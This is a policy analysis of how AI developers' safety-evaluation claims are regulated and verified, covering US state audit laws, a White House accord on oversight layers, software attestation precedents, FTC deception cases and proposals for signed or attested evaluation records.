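The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments rewrote it on the model of SB 53, which has no such requirement, and set a start date of 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

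Three states passed laws on outside audits in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois and California bills.

- Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year, and sets rules on auditors' access, on keeping the results and on publishing them.
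- California's SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a registry and bars anyone outside it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how the state could license auditors.

Illinois has the strongest mandate, while California has the more developed plan for deciding who can audit. A registry would let a customer confirm that Evaluator E is registered with the state, but the value of that check depends on standards that the working groups have not yet written.

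All of this could change if Congress overrides state law. The White House has proposed this, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents. The proposal was not law as of July 2026.

Developers can reuse much of their paperwork across several of these regimes. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from the non-profit evaluator METR, draws mainly on the EU code and also on SB 53. If Lab L kept one detailed result record, it could send that record to the AI Office and base its Californian summary on it.

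### The White House accord

The US government has also sought evidence for its own use. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) adds that the order provides for classified benchmarks. Officials finished the framework for these voluntary reviews by August, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework. In a coalition letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to release it. Even if the framework were public, customers would be unable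 to check results from classified tests, though those results could guide officials.

Three weeks later, on 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

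1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The superintelligence accord signed by Trump and technology leaders creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

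The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
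- By the same date, each will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then publish no findings. The auditor examines the company's controls, so it could conclude that Lab L's testing process works as intended without checking whether the HazardSet result was 12.

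Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent checks on the assessors' work.

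Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so such rules could bring it business, but she describes the gap accurately. The accord calls both the auditor and the board committee "independent" without defining the term, while the EU code defines it. Her preference for accreditation is more open to question, because existing schemes developed around security and privacy controls, and a firm can be good at those without knowing how to test whether a model will help someone make a weapon.

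The UK has treated the supply of assessors as a matter of industrial policy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and described specialist third-party firms as a relatively small part of it. It valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and projected more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI came down. The roadmap, published by a government that has since left office, was a plan to help the market grow and placed no duty on developers to produce evaluation evidence.

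### Two precedents from software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU to draw up a software bill of materials from 11 December 2027. The document must be in a commonly used, machine-readable format and cover at least the top-level components. Manufacturers need not publish it, but regulators can demand it. The Act doesn't name a format, so suppliers can use CycloneDX or SPDX now, though the Commission can later specify the format and the fields.

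As it stands, the duty would do little for Lab L's customers. A software bill of materials limited to top-level components could leave out the model's weights, and the Act covers a hosted service only when it is part of a product. The G7's minimum elements for AI could supply the missing fields, but they are voluntary.

After the SolarWinds attack, the US government decided to buy software only from suppliers that vouched for their own security practices. CISA published a common form for this in March 2024. The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed it to confirm that the company followed listed practices, such as keeping provenance records for components, but did not have to attach evidence.

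In January 2025, President Biden ordered a stronger version, in which suppliers would submit machine-readable statements with supporting evidence for CISA to check. President Trump cancelled that plan in June 2025. In January 2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew the instructions requiring agencies to collect the form. OMB called the process unproven and burdensome, and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies can still ask for the form.

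OMB's decision was a policy judgement, and there seems to be no published measurement of whether suppliers that signed became more secure. But the complaint is plausible, because "We follow secure practices" is easy to sign and hard for an outsider to disprove, much like "we tested Model M and found it safe". The government also abandoned the form before trying the version with evidence attached, so its experience counts against bare promises more than against detailed records such as "12 of 500 on HazardSet 1.2", which someone with access to the model can contradict.

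### When a signed claim is false

A false evaluation claim can already be illegal. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a commercial claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC has applied this rule to an AI test result. Workado, a software company, advertised that its tool was 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text. The FTC alleged in 2025 that the figure was about 53% on general-purpose text, because the company had built the underlying model for academic writing. Workado agreed to an order that requires it to have reliable evidence for such claims. The case was about applying a score from one kind of text to all kinds, not about forged data. A customer would make the same mistake by reading Lab L's "0 of 500"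 as proof of general safety.

Suppose an employee changes 12 to 10 in a file, and Lab L signs the file and uses it in its marketing. The signature would help the FTC establish what Lab L claimed and when. The FTC would still need Lab L's internal logs, a witness or a repeat of the test to show that the claim was false. The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents, which an ordinary verifier cannot do. Lab L might reply that the difference between 2.4% and 2.0% would not affect anyone's choice, and it might be right about so small a change.

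Deception law can also apply to omissions, which cryptography handles least well. If Lab L advertised only the best of 27 HazardSet results, the FTC could argue that the advertisement misled customers by leaving out the other 26, but those results would be hard to discover.

Insiders may have a financial reason to help verifiers if the customer is the government. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false statements to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share of the recovery. An employee who had seen all 27 results could therefore help a verifier more than another layer of signatures would.

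SB 53 prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model that gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

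Liability on its own could make voluntary claims vaguer, because precise statements are easier to prove false. A cautious lawyer might advise Lab L to replace its signed record with "our safest model yet", which is probably too vague to break the law. Rules that specify what a developer must report would prevent that substitution.

### Proposals for stronger evidence

Researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence that such rules could require. The simplest is an identifier in every report that points to the system the evaluator tested. Ristea and Mavroudis made this a condition for a bound claim. With this identifier, the AI Office could match a result to a release, and anyone who repeated the test could hold Lab L to the number it reported. For a downloadable model, a hash would serve as the identifier and take almost no effort to produce.

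For a hosted model, the provider would have to track its configurations and issue a new identifier whenever one changed materially. The main objection is that "materially" has no agreed definition. If every small change counted, a regulator might receive hundreds of notices and struggle to find the one that mattered. A provider left to decide alone might keep an old identifier after a change that weakened the model's safeguards.

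Regulators could go further and require the kind of signed, machine-readable result record that Wasi and colleagues propose. A program could then detect that a lab had left out the number of attempts, or that two companies had used different scorers. Investigators would also have an exact statement to compare with the company's logs. Signing takes little work, so most of the work would be in collecting settings that evaluators now leave out and protecting records that contain hazardous questions and answers.

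The main danger here is box-ticking, as it was with the software form. Lab L could fill in every field and sign the result of an easy test. A regulator could respond by requiring a specific test, but that risks fixing a standard too early. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. If a law had required SWE-bench Pro, the coding test that OpenAI recommended and later found faulty, developers would have had to keep reporting scores on it until legislators amended the law.

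A rule that specifies the fields of the record is safer than one that specifies the test, because the test version, settings, scorer and number of attempts will matter whichever test a developer uses.

The most demanding proposals would require evidence from the run itself, such as Schnabl and colleagues' enclave reports or the hardware attestation in Brundage and colleagues' highest level of audit. With a sound attestation, a regulator would no longer have to rely on Lab L's claim that the stated program had run on the stated weights. An enclave would mainly require code review and legal work, while a mathematical proof would mainly require computing.

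Such a requirement could quickly become outdated. If a law accepting attestation reports from a developer's own Intel or AMD machines had come into force in the summer of 2025, the TEE.fail attack would have undermined it by the end of October. Proofs are changing just as fast, becoming cheaper to produce. A detailed mandate could also favour the largest developers, which can afford specialist staff and spare hardware, over smaller companies whose models may pose less risk.

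The Cyber Resilience Act suggests a way to limit this problem. Legislators set the property the evidence must have, and a regulator chooses the acceptable methods and revises them. This approach depends heavily on the regulator, which needs engineers who can tell a sound attestation from a forged one. Companies may also hesitate to invest in a method that could lose approval the following year.

Of the three proposals, the stable identifier has the best case for immediate adoption. The EU, California and New York already require developers to report on their evaluations, so a model identifier would add one field to documents that companies have to write anyway. Signed records could follow once developers and evaluators agree on the fields. For now, attested runs make more sense as a condition in particular contracts or audits, where the parties can agree on the machine, the test and the host.
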